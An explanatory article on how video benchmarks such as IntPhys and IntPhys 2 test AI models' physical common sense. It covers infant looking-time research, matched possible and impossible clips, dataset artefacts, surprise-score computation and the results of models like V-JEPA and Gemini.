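# Measuring whether AI models understand physical events in video

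## What video tests of physical common sense try to measure

Physical common sense, which psychologists also call intuitive physics, is people's everyday expectations about how objects behave. Even people who have never studied physics expect a cup to stay in the cupboard after the door closes, and don't expect a ball to roll through a wall. Since the late 2010s, AI researchers have built video benchmarks, which are collections of short clips with a scoring rule, to test whether computer models have similar expectations. The scores are easy to compute but hard to interpret, as a single clip can show.

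Suppose a test clip shows a ball rolling behind a screen, and the ball is gone when the screen lifts. One model tracks the ball, estimates its position while it is hidden, and registers a large error when that spot turns out to be empty. A second program only compares each frame with the one before and reports sudden changes in the pixels. It can flag the clip too, and get the same credit, because the clip's maker had to remove the ball somehow, for instance by joining two renderings of the scene, and a join can leave a flicker.

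*Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics* (2026) describes a detector that picks out impossible clips in IntPhys, an early benchmark of computer-rendered scenes, without modelling objects or motion. The detector finds the frame where two matched clips first differ and picks the clip whose static background changes more at that frame. Using rendering noise of one or two grey levels out of 255, it found the impossible clip in all but 12 of 6,480 pairs.

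Picking the clip by its noise is a shortcut, a way to reach the right answer without the ability the test is meant to measure. The noise is a dataset artefact, an unintended regularity in the clips, questions or answer options that makes a shortcut possible. When a test contains an artefact, the score alone cannot show whether a model exploited it.

### The principles

Most benchmarks draw on the same short list of expectations. The definitions below follow *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025); the events are illustrations.

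| Principle | Expectation | An event that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Permanence | Objects do not appear from nothing or vanish, and they go on existing while hidden | The ball is gone when the screen lifts |
| Continuity | Objects move along unbroken paths | A toy goes behind one screen and comes out from another without crossing the gap |
| Solidity | Objects cannot overlap or pass through each other | A ball rolls through a wall |
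| Unchanging shape and colour | Objects do not change either one spontaneously | A cube goes behind the screen and a cone comes out |
| Support | Objects rest stably on a platform and fall without one | A box pushed off a shelf stays level with it |
| Gravity | Unsupported objects fall | A dropped ball hovers |
| Inertia | Inanimate objects do not alter their motion on their own | A rolling ball turns with nothing near it |
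| Collision | An object moves when a similar moving object hits it | The struck ball stays where it was |

The borders between these concepts are partly a matter of convention. Support and gravity differ mainly in how the experimenter sets up the scene. Testing solidity behind a screen is close to testing continuity, since a ball that ends up beyond a hidden wall might have passed through it or vanished and reappeared on the other side. Garrido and colleagues relabelled one benchmark's continuity clips as permanence because the set-up looked more like what other benchmarks called permanence. Scores for "solidity" from different benchmarks may therefore not be comparable.

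### The infant method and its critics

Many of these tests take their design from research on babies. The psychologist Jean Piaget observed that infants under eight or nine months do not search for an object they have just watched someone hide, and concluded that they could not represent it as still existing. But a baby might fail simply because searching is physically difficult. In 1985 Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman removed the need to search by measuring how long babies looked.

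Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon (2024), in *The Violation-of-Expectation Paradigm*, describe an experiment in which infants aged five and a half months watched a screen swing back and forth through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge, until their looking time fell to a preset level. This phase is called habituation. The experimenter then placed a box in the screen's path. In the possible event, the screen rose, hid the box and stopped against it at 120 degrees. In the impossible event, it swung through the full 180 degrees as if the box were not there. Infants looked longer at the impossible event. Comparing responses to a possible event and a matched impossible one is called the violation-of-expectation method.

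The standing objection is that infants also look longer at whatever is visually new. Habituation trials are meant to control for this. Before the test, the infants repeatedly see the full swing, so the impossible event looks familiar and the possible event, with its shorter swing, looks new. If novelty alone drove looking, they should have looked longer at the possible event.

This does not quite settle the question, because infants tend to prefer a familiar object when they have not finished taking it in. In a 1982 study, babies of three and a half months preferred a familiar object after 10 seconds of exposure and a new one after 30. So the infants in the drawbridge study may have looked longer at the full swing because they were still taking it in. Two results count against that explanation. The preference disappeared when the box stood out of the screen's path or was absent. And in a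 later version with infants of three and a half months, those who habituated quickly looked longer at the impossible event, while those who never habituated looked equally at both. If unfinished processing explained the preference, the infants who never habituated should have shown it too.

Other low-level explanations are more ingenious. In one study, a tall toy rabbit passed behind a screen with a high window but did not appear in the window. Infants looked longer at this than at a short rabbit doing the same. Critics proposed that infants attend only to a thin strip at the height of the rabbit's face, and that they looked longer at the tall rabbit because its strip contained the new window. But when infants had first seen two tall rabbits, one on each side of the screen, they could infer that no rabbit had to pass the window. These infants looked equally long at the two events, which the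 strip theory does not obviously explain.

In *Should infant psychology rely on the violation-of-expectation method?*, Paulus (2022) answers "not anymore". He argues that a typical scene has too many features to predict which ones an infant will treat as novel, and that no set of control conditions covers them all. Stahl and Kibbe (2022) defended the method in reply. Margoni and colleagues, one of whom helped invent the method, concede that a difference in looking alone is "never sufficient to draw firm conclusions".

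The best evidence on the dispute comes from *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour* (Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues, 2024), which pooled 76 studies of 1,899 infants, covering expectations about people as well as objects. Infants looked about 2.1 seconds longer at unexpected events and about 1.7 seconds longer at events that were only visually new, a difference that was not statistically significant once standardised. But the two effects had different predictors. Habituation increased only the response to visual novelty, and only the response to unexpected events shrank with age. Publication bias may have inflated the effect of unexpected events, and one correction cuts its standardised size from 0.29 to 0.17. Even so, the critics seem to be right that novelty lengthens looking about as much as impossibility does, but wrong that the two are one effect.

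A model usually gets no habituation phase, so benchmark designers must match the possible and impossible clips very closely to keep visual novelty from affecting the result.

### Three kinds of model and four ways to question them

Predictive video models learn by filling in hidden or future parts of a video. Some, such as VideoMAEv2, fill in pixels. Others, such as Meta's V-JEPA family, fill in representations, the internal numerical descriptions a model computes from the video. Video-language models, such as Qwen3-VL, take video and text and answer in text. Video generators, such as Sora or Seedance 2.0, produce new footage from a prompt. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between whether a clip is coherent from frame to frame and whether the world it depicts is consistent. This distinction is especially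 useful for generators. For example, footage of a curtain blowing over three balls can look flawless but end with only two balls.

Researchers test these models in four ways. Surprise tests, which are the closest to the infant method, have the model predict what comes next and use its prediction error on the following frames as a stand-in for looking time. Outcome prediction tests stop the clip early and require a forecast. Among the 16 benchmarks surveyed in *Benchmarks for Physical Reasoning AI* (Melnik, Schiewer and colleagues, 2023), Physion tests whether a model can predict if two objects will touch, and ShapeStacks tests whether it can predict if a stack will stand. Text questions can also cover what caused an event or what would have happened without it, and CLEVRER includes both kinds. The obvious way to test a video generator is to have it produce a scene and then judge the scene's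 physics. *LikePhys* (2025) instead compares the likelihood a generator assigns to matched valid and invalid clips, which makes it similar to a surprise test.

The choice of method limits which models researchers can compare. Garrido and colleagues could not compute a surprise score for models that only output text, so they showed those models both clips and asked which one broke the laws of physics. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, declined to choose in roughly 10 to 15% of cases, and each refusal counted as an error. Part of any gap between a predictive model and a video-language model can come from how the models answer, and it is rarely clear how much.

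### Simulation and cues

People's own physical judgements have two main explanations, and the same two are available for a model that scores well.

One account of physical common sense is that it relies on mental simulation. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (Xu and Cai, 2026) traces the prominent modern form of this idea to a 2013 paper by Peter Battaglia, Jessica Hamrick and Joshua Tenenbaum, who proposed that people predict what will happen by running an approximate internal "physics engine". To predict whether a leaning tower of blocks will fall, the engine represents the blocks and simulates how they move under gravity. Some AI researchers have built this kind of simulation directly into their systems, using hand-coded objects in three-dimensional space.

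The other is reliance on visible cues. The psychologists David Gilden and Dennis Proffitt argued in 1989 that people use rules of thumb to judge which of two colliding balls is heavier, for example that the ball moving faster after the impact is lighter. A person or model relying on cues could judge the tower just by having learned that tall, tilted stacks tend to fall.

In ordinary scenes the two accounts give the same answers, because the cues usually work. Benchmarks can accidentally make the accounts even harder to distinguish. Melnik and colleagues point out that mass should become apparent only through interaction, such as a collision, but many benchmarks tie it to size, so a single frame reveals it. A model can then get full marks by reading mass from size, and the test doesn't show whether it could have learned anything from the collision.

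### Five working criteria

To separate the accounts, a test needs cases where the cues and the physics lead to different answers. The five criteria below describe tests that a system relying on cues should fail. They do not define understanding, because a system with enough cues could in principle pass all of them, and people do not pass every such test.

1. The answer changes when the physics changes. In one infant study a gloved hand released a box in midair and the box stayed put. Infants of four and a half months looked longer at this than at a box released on a platform. When the hand kept hold of the box in the same two positions, the difference vanished. The pictures had barely changed, but the box now had support.

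2. The answer stays the same when only appearance changes. New colours, textures or lighting should not affect whether a ball can pass through a wall. Infants can trip here too. In unpublished pilot work, Baillargeon found that infants tended to look longer at the *possible* support event when a salient melody accompanied both events, and that the pattern reversed without the music.

3. The answer holds in new scenes. PHYRE, a set of two-dimensional puzzles in which the player places a ball so as to make two objects touch, shows how much can go missing. Its standard baseline scored 77% on new puzzles built from familiar templates and 37% on unfamiliar templates, on a measure that rewards solving a puzzle in few attempts. The best later systems in the survey by Melnik and colleagues reached 86% and 56%.

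4. The answer rests on the part of the video where the event happens. Xu and Cai measured prediction error over the whole picture, and then only at the place and time where the violation was visible. For a small V-JEPA model trained on footage from young children's head cameras, the two measures disagreed on 43 of 150 matched pairs. In 19 of those the model was right on the whole picture and wrong at the violation itself. A conventional score counts those 19 as successes.

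5. The answer survives unfamiliar physics. Given evidence that a scene follows unusual rules, expectations should shift to fit. Infants of 11 months saw a medium-sized cylinder roll down a ramp and knock a toy bug halfway along a track. They then looked longer if a small cylinder sent the bug all the way to the end than if a large one did. Where the medium cylinder had already sent it to the end, they looked equally at both. This is the most demanding of the five, and a model could fail it and still have a serviceable grasp of ordinary physics.

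An infant or a model can also fail a test for reasons other than lacking the concept being tested. In one solidity experiment, girls of four and a half months reacted when an object rolled through an obstacle behind a screen, but boys of the same age did not. Margoni and colleagues think the boys couldn't tell whether the obstacle was in the object's path, because depth vision matures later in boys. With a layout that avoided this problem, both sexes detected the violation at two and a half months. V-JEPA has a similar problem on InfLevel, a benchmark filmed with real objects. Judging the benchmark's solidity and gravity clips requires remembering an earlier clip that shows the objects' properties, but V-JEPA processes only three or four seconds of video at a time. A score near chance on those clips is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't understand solidity or gravity.

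## Making clips that differ only in their physics

Designers can get matched clips from a simulator, staged filming or existing footage. More realistic sources give them less control over differences other than the physics.

### Where the clips come from

In a simulator, the designer sets every position, texture and light, and can rerun a scene with a single change. The designer also knows what happened in each scene, including where a hidden object was and on which frame two versions start to differ. IntPhys (2018) and GRASP, a later benchmark for models that answer in words, use simulated scenes. According to *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026), the development split of IntPhys has 180 possible and 180 impossible clips, while its training split has only possible ones. A model can therefore use the training clips to adapt to the simulated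 world, but cannot learn from them what an impossible clip looks like. Wang, Hu and colleagues report in *PhysMRV* (2026) that the physics part of GRASP has 4,096 clips with yes/no questions.

Simulated scenes can look odd, which affects people as well as models. In *IntPhys 2*, Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025) attribute people's lower scores on the original IntPhys to the artificial walls that hid objects. They built the successor in Unreal Engine, a video-game engine, with realistic light and shadow. They also hid objects in more natural ways, such as by turning a cup, sending a hot-air balloon up past them, or moving the camera behind a wall and back. Rendering all 1,416 clips took one hour, but the team had to design every task by hand and could vary only the objects and surroundings automatically. They deliberately kept the benchmark small because more clips would mostly have been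 near-copies that someone might train a model on.

InfLevel, a 2022 benchmark whose authors include Renée Baillargeon, uses clips of real objects filmed in a laboratory, so the scenes don't look artificial. But a real ball can't pass through a solid wall, so someone has to fake the event with a hidden mechanism, sleight of hand or a cut. Each trick takes work and may leave a trace in the clip. Two takes also never match pixel for pixel, because a hand moves slightly differently each time.

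Existing footage offers the most variety, but it contains no impossible events unless someone edits them in. Designers who use it usually change the test and look for pairs of similar clips that call for different answers. Minimal Video Pairs (MVP), which Meta FAIR's *Leaderboard* lists beside IntPhys 2, automatically pairs clips from several datasets this way. Such clips will usually differ in more ways than two runs of one simulation.

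### Four clips of a ball and a brick

Both IntPhys benchmarks use matched sets of four clips. In the example from Bordes and colleagues, a silver ball rolls down a path, and a brick may or may not be in its way.

| | Ball keeps to its path | Ball changes course |
|---|---|---|
| **Brick in the way** | Impossible: the ball goes through the brick | Possible: the ball hits the brick |
| **No brick** | Possible: nothing stops the ball | Impossible: the ball turns with nothing to turn it |

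Each row and each column has one possible and one impossible clip, so someone who knows only how the ball moved, or only whether there was a brick, can do no better than guess whether a clip is possible.

A surprise test compares the two clips in each row, because they share a setting. Suppose a model's prediction error goes up whenever a ball turns, whether or not it hit a brick. The model gets the row without the brick right and the row with the brick wrong, so it scores 50%. If the benchmark had only the row without the brick, the same model would score 100%.

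Only the combination of path and brick still separates the possible clips from the impossible ones. A system has to use both to tell the clips apart, but it doesn't have to understand physics. A classifier trained on labelled clips could learn to associate the visual pattern "brick plus straight path" with the label "impossible".

That is easier when scenes resemble each other, as they do in IntPhys 2. Its tests of permanence, continuity, and unchanging shape and colour share eight tasks, six of which recur in seven to nine environments. A classifier trained on the turning cup in a desert has already learned most of what it needs for the turning cup in a car park. A model that was never trained on labelled clips doesn't have this help. If it predicts that balls will turn at bricks because it has processed a lot of ordinary video, it has learned something close to what the test is meant to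 measure.

### How clips leak

The four-clip design balances the features that the designer chooses to vary, but it doesn't remove artifacts from rendering. In IntPhys, which uses this design, faint background noise still revealed the impossible clip in almost every pair.

Bordes and colleagues list the usual sources of such noise, which people rarely notice. Clouds and wind move differently in each run, the light shifts slightly, and MP4 compression adds errors. Compression software stores most frames as changes from neighbouring frames, so an event in one part of the picture can alter pixels elsewhere.

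Random visual variation, such as changing clouds, affects possible and impossible clips alike and pushes a model's score towards chance. But if the designer makes the impossible clips by a different procedure, such as joining two renderings, the clouds can differ in a way that correlates with the answer. A model can then use them to identify the impossible clips without judging the physics.

IntPhys 2 has a debug set to measure sensitivity to random noise. It contains five simple scenes with a static camera and brightly coloured objects. Each scene has the usual four clips, and the team rendered each clip three times, changing only the noise, for a total of 60. A video-language model gets credit only if it answers correctly on all three versions of a clip.

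The team plotted V-JEPA's prediction error over time for one scene and found that the differences between versions were small compared with the rises and falls they shared. This is only limited reassurance, because V-JEPA's error in that scene was no higher when the ball failed to reappear than when it came back, so the noise could not be compared with a response to the violation. Some of the harder scenes also have leaves moving in front of the camera, which the debug set does not cover.

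Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, ran a check that bears more directly on leaks. They trained a simple classifier to tell possible from impossible IntPhys 2 clips using only colour statistics and differences between frames. On scenes left out of its training, it scored 50.0%, which is chance. The same kind of classifier scored 57.9% when it used V-JEPA 2's representations. So these simple statistics don't reveal which clips are impossible, though they could still miss a flicker in a single frame, which is the kind of leak IntPhys had.

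Another kind of leak is harder to remove because it comes from the event itself. A ball that vanishes mid-roll or jumps across a gap breaks a physical rule, but it also moves in a way that is rare in any video, so a model may respond to the unusual motion without representing objects at all. *Tracking Is Not Permanence* (2026) examined filmed impossible events in which an object leaves a closed hand. Across three datasets, V-JEPA 2's prediction error followed the amount of movement in the picture and never the moment people rated as surprising.

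Movement can also lead a model to the wrong answer. Xu and Cai show an IntPhys pair in which three models made larger errors on the *possible* clip. They suspect the cause is an object that moves only in that clip, but they have not tested this.

IntPhys 2 avoids showing abnormal motion partly by hiding objects. In all its tests, something goes out of view, so the violation can happen unseen, between two stretches of ordinary movement. The drawback is that the benchmark also tests memory, since a model has to remember the object while it is hidden.

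### The splits and the 2025 scores

The main set has 1,012 clips from 253 scenes. *From Priors to Perception* (2026) reports that 506 are possible and 506 impossible, so a model that always answers "possible" gets half right. Solidity has 292 clips, and each of the other three principles has 240.

Bordes and colleagues divide the main set into three levels. Easy scenes have a tiled floor, a sky, and spheres and cubes in bright colours. Medium scenes have more varied backgrounds and textured shapes. Hard scenes have cluttered backgrounds and realistic objects such as suitcases and air-conditioning units.

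Another 344 clips from 86 scenes form the held-out set. They resemble the hard level, and all use a moving camera. The clips are public but the correct answers are not, so getting a score requires submitting a model's answers to Meta FAIR. This guards against models that have trained on the main set, because such a model should score higher there than on the held-out clips.

The table gives the 2025 results from Bordes and colleagues as percentages. The main-set figures come from each model's best run. Cosmos-4B is a predictive model that Nvidia built to generate video.

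| | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main | IntPhys 2, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.30 | 53.75 | 54.65 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.22 | 57.51 | 56.40 |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59.40 | 53.75 | 53.49 |
| Cosmos-4B | 85.42 | 49.41 | 48.84 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.39 | 55.63 | 56.10 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 55.81 | 52.27 | 52.10 |
| GPT-4o | – | 53.75 | 53.19 |
| Qwen-VL 2.5 | – | 52.27 | 49.12 |
| People | – | 96.44 | 92.44 |

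V-JEPA scored 98.30% on IntPhys but 54.65% on the held-out set. The held-out set has two pairs per scene, 172 in total, and V-JEPA got 94 right, eight more than guessing would give on average. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 56.10%, and people scored 92.44%.

The comparison with people slightly favors the predictive models. They chose between two matched clips, while people and the video-language models judged each clip by itself, which is harder. When Bordes and colleagues tested the predictive models on single clips, their accuracy was even closer to chance.

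No model scored much lower on the held-out set than on the main set, so there is no sign that any had trained on the main clips. But the scores were so low that they left little room for a drop.

### The scores of 2026

Results from 2026 that use no labelled IntPhys 2 clips are in the same range. PhiZero (Shang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) translates each clip into a string of learned symbols for what changes from moment to moment, then picks the clip in each pair with the more probable string. It scored 56.34% on the main set. That is the highest score in the paper's comparison, but the comparison leaves out V-JEPA 2, which had reached 57.51% the year before.

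Higher scores come from readouts, which are small classifiers trained on a frozen model's representations. In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026) trained readouts on labelled IntPhys 2 clips and counted a scene as correct only if both possible clips ranked above both impossible ones. The best readout, trained on VideoMAE, got 73.9% of scenes right. One trained on V-JEPA 2 got 66.0%, with a standard deviation of nearly 12 points over three training runs. Both results are well above the one scene in six that random rankings would get right.

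The readout scores are not comparable with the scores in the table, because the readouts had labels to learn from and might have picked up visual patterns that recur across IntPhys 2 scenes. They do show that the representations contain information that correlates with the answer, even where prediction error barely reflects it. The signal is weaker on single clips, where *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports that trained readouts score roughly 55% to 68%, well below what the same models achieve on IntPhys and InfLevel.

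Newer versions have long since replaced the models in the table, so these results are weak evidence about the strongest video-language models of late 2026. The closest evidence comes from a related benchmark, IntPhys-X, whose tasks require combining sight and sound. *Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics* reports an average of 65.3% for Google's Gemini-4 Argon on the scenarios that give no examples first. People score between 84% and 99% on the benchmark. Current models probably still trail people on IntPhys 2 as well, but IntPhys-X scores can't be used to estimate IntPhys 2 scores.

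### What besides physics could explain the drop

V-JEPA lost more than 40 points between the two benchmarks, which differed in several ways besides scene complexity. The drop may mean that it had some grasp of physics in simple scenes and could not apply it in complex ones, but the other differences may also have contributed.

V-JEPA's IntPhys score may have been too high because the model responded to background noise in the clips. Xu and Cai's error maps provide weak evidence of this. For the one IntPhys pair they show, the errors of the two largest V-JEPA models differed between the clips well outside the area of the violation. Retesting V-JEPA on IntPhys clips with the noise removed would be far more informative than this single pair.

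**Moving cameras.** The camera movement added in IntPhys 2 is hard to blame for the drop in scores, even though it changes every pixel and could swamp the response to a small object. Bordes and colleagues found that models stayed close to chance with a fixed camera too, and that V-JEPA and V-JEPA 2 did somewhat better when the camera moved. On continuity, V-JEPA 2 scored 75.00% with a moving camera and 57.69% with a fixed one. This does not show that movement helps, because the two conditions use different tasks and the groups are small.

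Objects in IntPhys 2 can stay hidden for longer than in the earlier benchmarks. Clips last about ten seconds, but V-JEPA did best when it processed 16 frames at six frames a second, which is less than three seconds of video. By the time a hidden object should reappear, the frames that showed it have often dropped out of the model's input. Bordes and colleagues say that a window this short makes most of the tests impossible. V-JEPA's low scores are therefore weak evidence about its understanding of physics, as they were on parts of InfLevel.

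A longer window alone does not seem to solve the problem. In the debug scene where V-JEPA showed no response to the missing ball, its input reached back almost 200 frames, enough to include the ball before it was hidden. Yuan, Cao and colleagues (2026) suggest in *HERA* that the few early frames showing the object lose influence on the prediction as recent frames without it accumulate.

Yuan and colleagues built an add-on that stores pieces of the early, middle and recent input and lets V-JEPA 2's predictor look them up. The rest of the model stays frozen, and the add-on trains without labels for what is physically possible. Accuracy on the main set rose from 52.57% to 54.35%, or nine more correct pairs out of 506.

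Accuracy improved much more on some groups of clips. With a fixed camera, accuracy on unchanging shape and colour rose from 46.15% (24 of 52 pairs) to 63.46% (33 of 52). But that is a gain of only nine pairs, and the team chose the most favourable input length separately for each group. If memory is the main obstacle, supplying it this way removes only a small part of that obstacle.

**Frame rate.** When a model takes a fixed number of frames, spacing them further apart covers more time but captures movement less smoothly. At two frames a second, 16 frames cover eight seconds, but a rolling ball appears to jump from place to place. The Gemini models take one frame per second of video, so a ball could pass through a brick between two frames. Bordes and colleagues stretched the clips so that Gemini received more frames. Most of the video-language models got worse with more frames, which suggests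 that gaps between frames were not their main problem and that they had difficulty handling long inputs.

Models trained mostly on real footage may process game-engine scenes poorly because the rendering is unfamiliar, especially when the scenes are cluttered. If clutter causes errors, accuracy should fall from the easy level to the hard one. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy does fall, from 64.42% to 56.75% to 54.46%, but V-JEPA 2's rises, from 54.00% to 58.50% to 59.38%. Clutter may therefore explain some of Gemini's errors, but probably not V-JEPA 2's. The engine's look is harder to rule out as a cause because all three levels share it.

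A model can also fail because its encoding loses an object before the clip tests any physics. Bordes and colleagues converted Cosmos's internal encoding of one debug clip back into pictures. After a few frames, the ball no longer appeared properly in these pictures, although it was still in plain view in the original clip. They suspect that the ball was too small for the encoding to preserve, but call this speculative. We therefore can't use a failure on that clip to judge whether Cosmos represents hidden objects as persisting, because the encoding lost the ball while it was still visible.

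## Scoring a model by its surprise

V-JEPA cannot answer questions about a clip, so its results on IntPhys and IntPhys 2 come from its prediction errors. Each error is the distance between two lists of numbers, one predicted by the model and one computed from the clip. Researchers call this distance a surprise score and treat it as a measure of how unexpected the clip was.

### From frames to a score

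V-JEPA has three parts. An encoder turns frames into representations. A predictor takes the representations of the visible part of a video and estimates those of a missing part. A second encoder, a slowly updated copy of the first, computes the representations that the predictor should have produced. In training, the missing part is a set of large blocks cut out of the picture. In the test, it is the future. Garrido and colleagues use this procedure:

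1. Take a window of consecutive frames, usually 16, from the start of the clip. The first few frames are the context, and the rest are the future.
2. Encode the context frames.
3. Predict the representations of the future frames.
4. Run the whole window through the second encoder and keep only the output for the future frames.
5. Add up the absolute differences between the predicted and the actual representations.
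6. Move the window two frames along and repeat to the end of the clip.
7. Average the errors over all windows, or take the largest.

As a formula, the surprise for the window that starts at frame *t* is

*S*(*t*) = ‖ *p*(*f*(context)) − *g*(window) ‖₁

where *f* is the encoder, *p* the predictor and *g* the second encoder, with its output cut down to the future frames. The bars with a 1 stand for the sum of absolute differences.

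Step 2 is easy to get wrong. Hristov and colleagues point out that if a program encodes the whole window before discarding the future part, the future frames influence the prediction.

In this invented example, a representation has only two numbers. A ball rolls behind a screen, which then lifts to reveal the ball in clip A but not in clip B. For the last window, the model predicts (0.8, 0.3) in both clips. The real frames in clip A give (0.7, 0.5), so the error is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. The real frames in clip B give (0.2, 0.4), so the error is 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7.

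| Window | Clip A (possible) | Clip B (impossible) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Empty scene | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2. Ball rolls in | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3. Ball goes behind the screen | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 4. Ball is hidden | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 5. Screen lifts | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| **Average** | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| **Maximum** | 0.5 | 0.7 |

Clip B scores higher on either measure, so the model gets the pair right. Its accuracy on a benchmark is the share of pairs it gets right. The method is still in use. *LeWorldModel* (2026) applies it to a model of small simulated worlds and reports higher errors when an object jumps to a random place than when nothing disturbs the scene.

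### What each setting costs

The average works better for pairs because errors the two clips share cancel out when their averages are compared. Suppose the missing ball had raised the last error in clip B only to 0.4. The averages would still differ, at 0.30 and 0.28, but both maximums would be 0.5, the error when the ball rolled in.

The maximum is usually better for judging a single clip. In a third clip, which is physically possible, leaves blow about throughout and the errors are 0.4, 0.5, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. The average is 0.42, higher than that of the impossible clip B, so any threshold on the average that flags B also flags this clip. A threshold of 0.6 on the maximum classifies all three clips correctly.

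Garrido and colleagues found the same pattern on the private test set of IntPhys, which has 3,600 clips for each principle. The table gives percent error rates for their largest V-JEPA model. For single clips, the error rate is the chance that a random possible clip gets a higher surprise score than a random impossible one. Guessing gives 50% in every column.

| | Pairs, average | Pairs, maximum | Single clips, average | Single clips, maximum |
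|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanence | 0.3 | 4.4 | 38.3 | 19.2 |
| Unchanging shape | 0.0 | 4.4 | 39.2 | 21.9 |
| Continuity | 0.1 | 12.9 | 37.1 | 29.7 |

So the same model is almost perfect or fairly poor depending on whether it has a matched clip for comparison. On the public permanence clips, the average error was about 0.57 for impossible clips and 0.56 for possible ones. Within a pair, the impossible clip's error was only 0.008 higher on average, which is less than the ordinary variation between scenes. Comparing matched clips removes that variation and leaves the small difference. But when the margin is this small, an unintended difference between the clips, such as the rendering noise in IntPhys, might also determine which one gets the higher error.

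The gap between error rates on pairs and on single clips is widest for violations that happen out of sight. When an object broke continuity behind a screen, V-JEPA's error rate using average surprise was 0.2% on pairs and 31% on single clips. Using maximum surprise, the single-clip error rate was 44%.

Even the single-clip figures overstate how well a model would detect impossible events, because they measure only how well its scores rank clips. A detector also needs a fixed threshold. When Hristov and colleagues set one for V-JEPA 2 using separate scenes, it wrongly flagged about 69% of possible clips as impossible.

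The score also depends on the length of the context. For each principle, Garrido and colleagues mostly used whichever length scored best. This shows what the model can do under favourable settings, but choosing the length this way requires the test's answers, which nobody would have for new video. They chose lengths the same way for the other models, and V-JEPA's score fell only slightly when they fixed the context at two frames and had the model predict the next 14.

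They suggest that such a short context works because a long prediction from the present can still include a ball that is in view now. With a long context, the model may fail to predict the return of a ball that appeared early and then went out of sight. They have not tested this explanation.

On IntPhys, they avoided choosing a length by keeping the smallest error across all lengths for each starting frame. This also filters out some errors caused by physically possible events, such as an object entering the scene.

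The best frame rate also differed between benchmarks. On IntPhys, V-JEPA did best at 7.5 frames a second, so a 16-frame window covered just over two seconds. On GRASP the best rate was five frames a second. Garrido and colleagues suspect that frame rate is one reason for V-JEPA's poor results on collisions.

### Representations or pixels

The procedure also works for models that predict pixels, such as VideoMAEv2. For these models, step 4 uses the real pixels instead of an encoder's output.

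There are good reasons to expect pixel models to give different results from models that predict in a learned representation. A pixel model's error includes every detail it gets wrong. If leaves are moving behind a rolling ball, no model can predict where each leaf will be, and the error from the leaves can obscure the error from a missing ball that would have filled only a few pixels. When several futures are possible, a model trained to minimise squared pixel error does best by predicting their average, which is a blur. An encoder that learns together with its predictor can drop details like the exact position of each leaf, so more of the remaining error may come from objects and how they move.

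The encoder can also discard too much. It might lose the ball, as Cosmos's encoding seems to have done in the IntPhys 2 debug clip. In the extreme case, it could give every video the same representation, which would make every prediction perfect but useless. V-JEPA uses a slowly updated second encoder to prevent this. Since each model measures error in its own representation, two models can be compared by their accuracies but not by their raw errors.

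### The 2025 V-JEPA study

In their February 2025 study, Garrido and colleagues compared V-JEPA with VideoMAEv2, two video-language models (Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro), and untrained networks with random settings, which gave a baseline for what a model can score without learning anything. V-JEPA picked the impossible clip in 98% of pairs on IntPhys, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel. The other trained models did only slightly better than the untrained networks. Qwen2-VL usually gave the two possible answers almost equal probability, so its wrong answers did not mask a confident judgement. Both video-language models date from 2024, so their results are weak evidence about current ones.

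The researchers then broke the results down by principle, using a smaller V-JEPA that they trained five times on HowTo100M, a collection of online tutorial videos. The table lists the model's average accuracy, in percent, on every principle where it did significantly better than 20 untrained networks.

| Benchmark | Principle | V-JEPA | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntPhys | Permanence | 85.7 | 51.4 |
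| IntPhys | Continuity | 86.3 | 51.2 |
| IntPhys | Unchanging shape | 83.7 | 51.7 |
| GRASP | Support | 98.1 | 58.4 |
| GRASP | Gravity | 74.9 | 55.3 |
| GRASP | Permanence | 70.7 | 54.1 |
| GRASP | Continuity | 65.0 | 55.0 |
| GRASP | Inertia | 62.0 | 54.3 |
| InfLevel | Permanence | 72.1 | 52.5 |

There was no significant gain for unchanging colour, solidity or collision on GRASP, or for gravity or solidity on InfLevel.

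Garrido and colleagues conclude that V-JEPA handles the properties of single objects well and interactions between objects badly, perhaps because its training videos contain few clear interactions. One exception is colour, a single-object property on which V-JEPA failed, as they acknowledge. Another is support, which involves two objects but produced the highest score in the table.

V-JEPA may also have failed on InfLevel because those clips depend on an earlier clip that it could not keep in memory. The team tried relabelling the clips so that no memory was needed, for example by assuming that every cup has a bottom. V-JEPA's accuracy rose, but so did that of the untrained networks, which suggests that a shortcut could solve the relabelled clips.

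### Repeating the comparison

Two later papers ran the same kind of test on more models. *Back to the Features* (Baldassarre, Szafraniec and colleagues, 2025) introduced DINO-world, which predicts the representations of a frozen, pretrained image encoder. *Rethinking JEPA* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduced SALT, which first trains an encoder to fill in missing pixels, then freezes it and trains a second model to predict its representations.

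| Model | What it predicts | Tested by | IntPhys | GRASP | InfLevel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA, large encoder | Representations learned jointly | Baldassarre and colleagues | 92.2 | 67.0 | 58.9 |
| V-JEPA, huge encoder | Representations learned jointly | Baldassarre and colleagues | 89.4 | 73.0 | 59.9 |
| DINO-world | Representations from a frozen image encoder | Baldassarre and colleagues | 91.3 | 76.0 | 63.7 |
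| SALT, huge encoder | Representations from a frozen pixel-trained encoder | Li and colleagues | 95.8 | 58.0 | 58.2 |
| Cosmos-4B | Compressed codes for rebuilding the picture | Baldassarre and colleagues | 99.5 | 60.1 | 44.8 |
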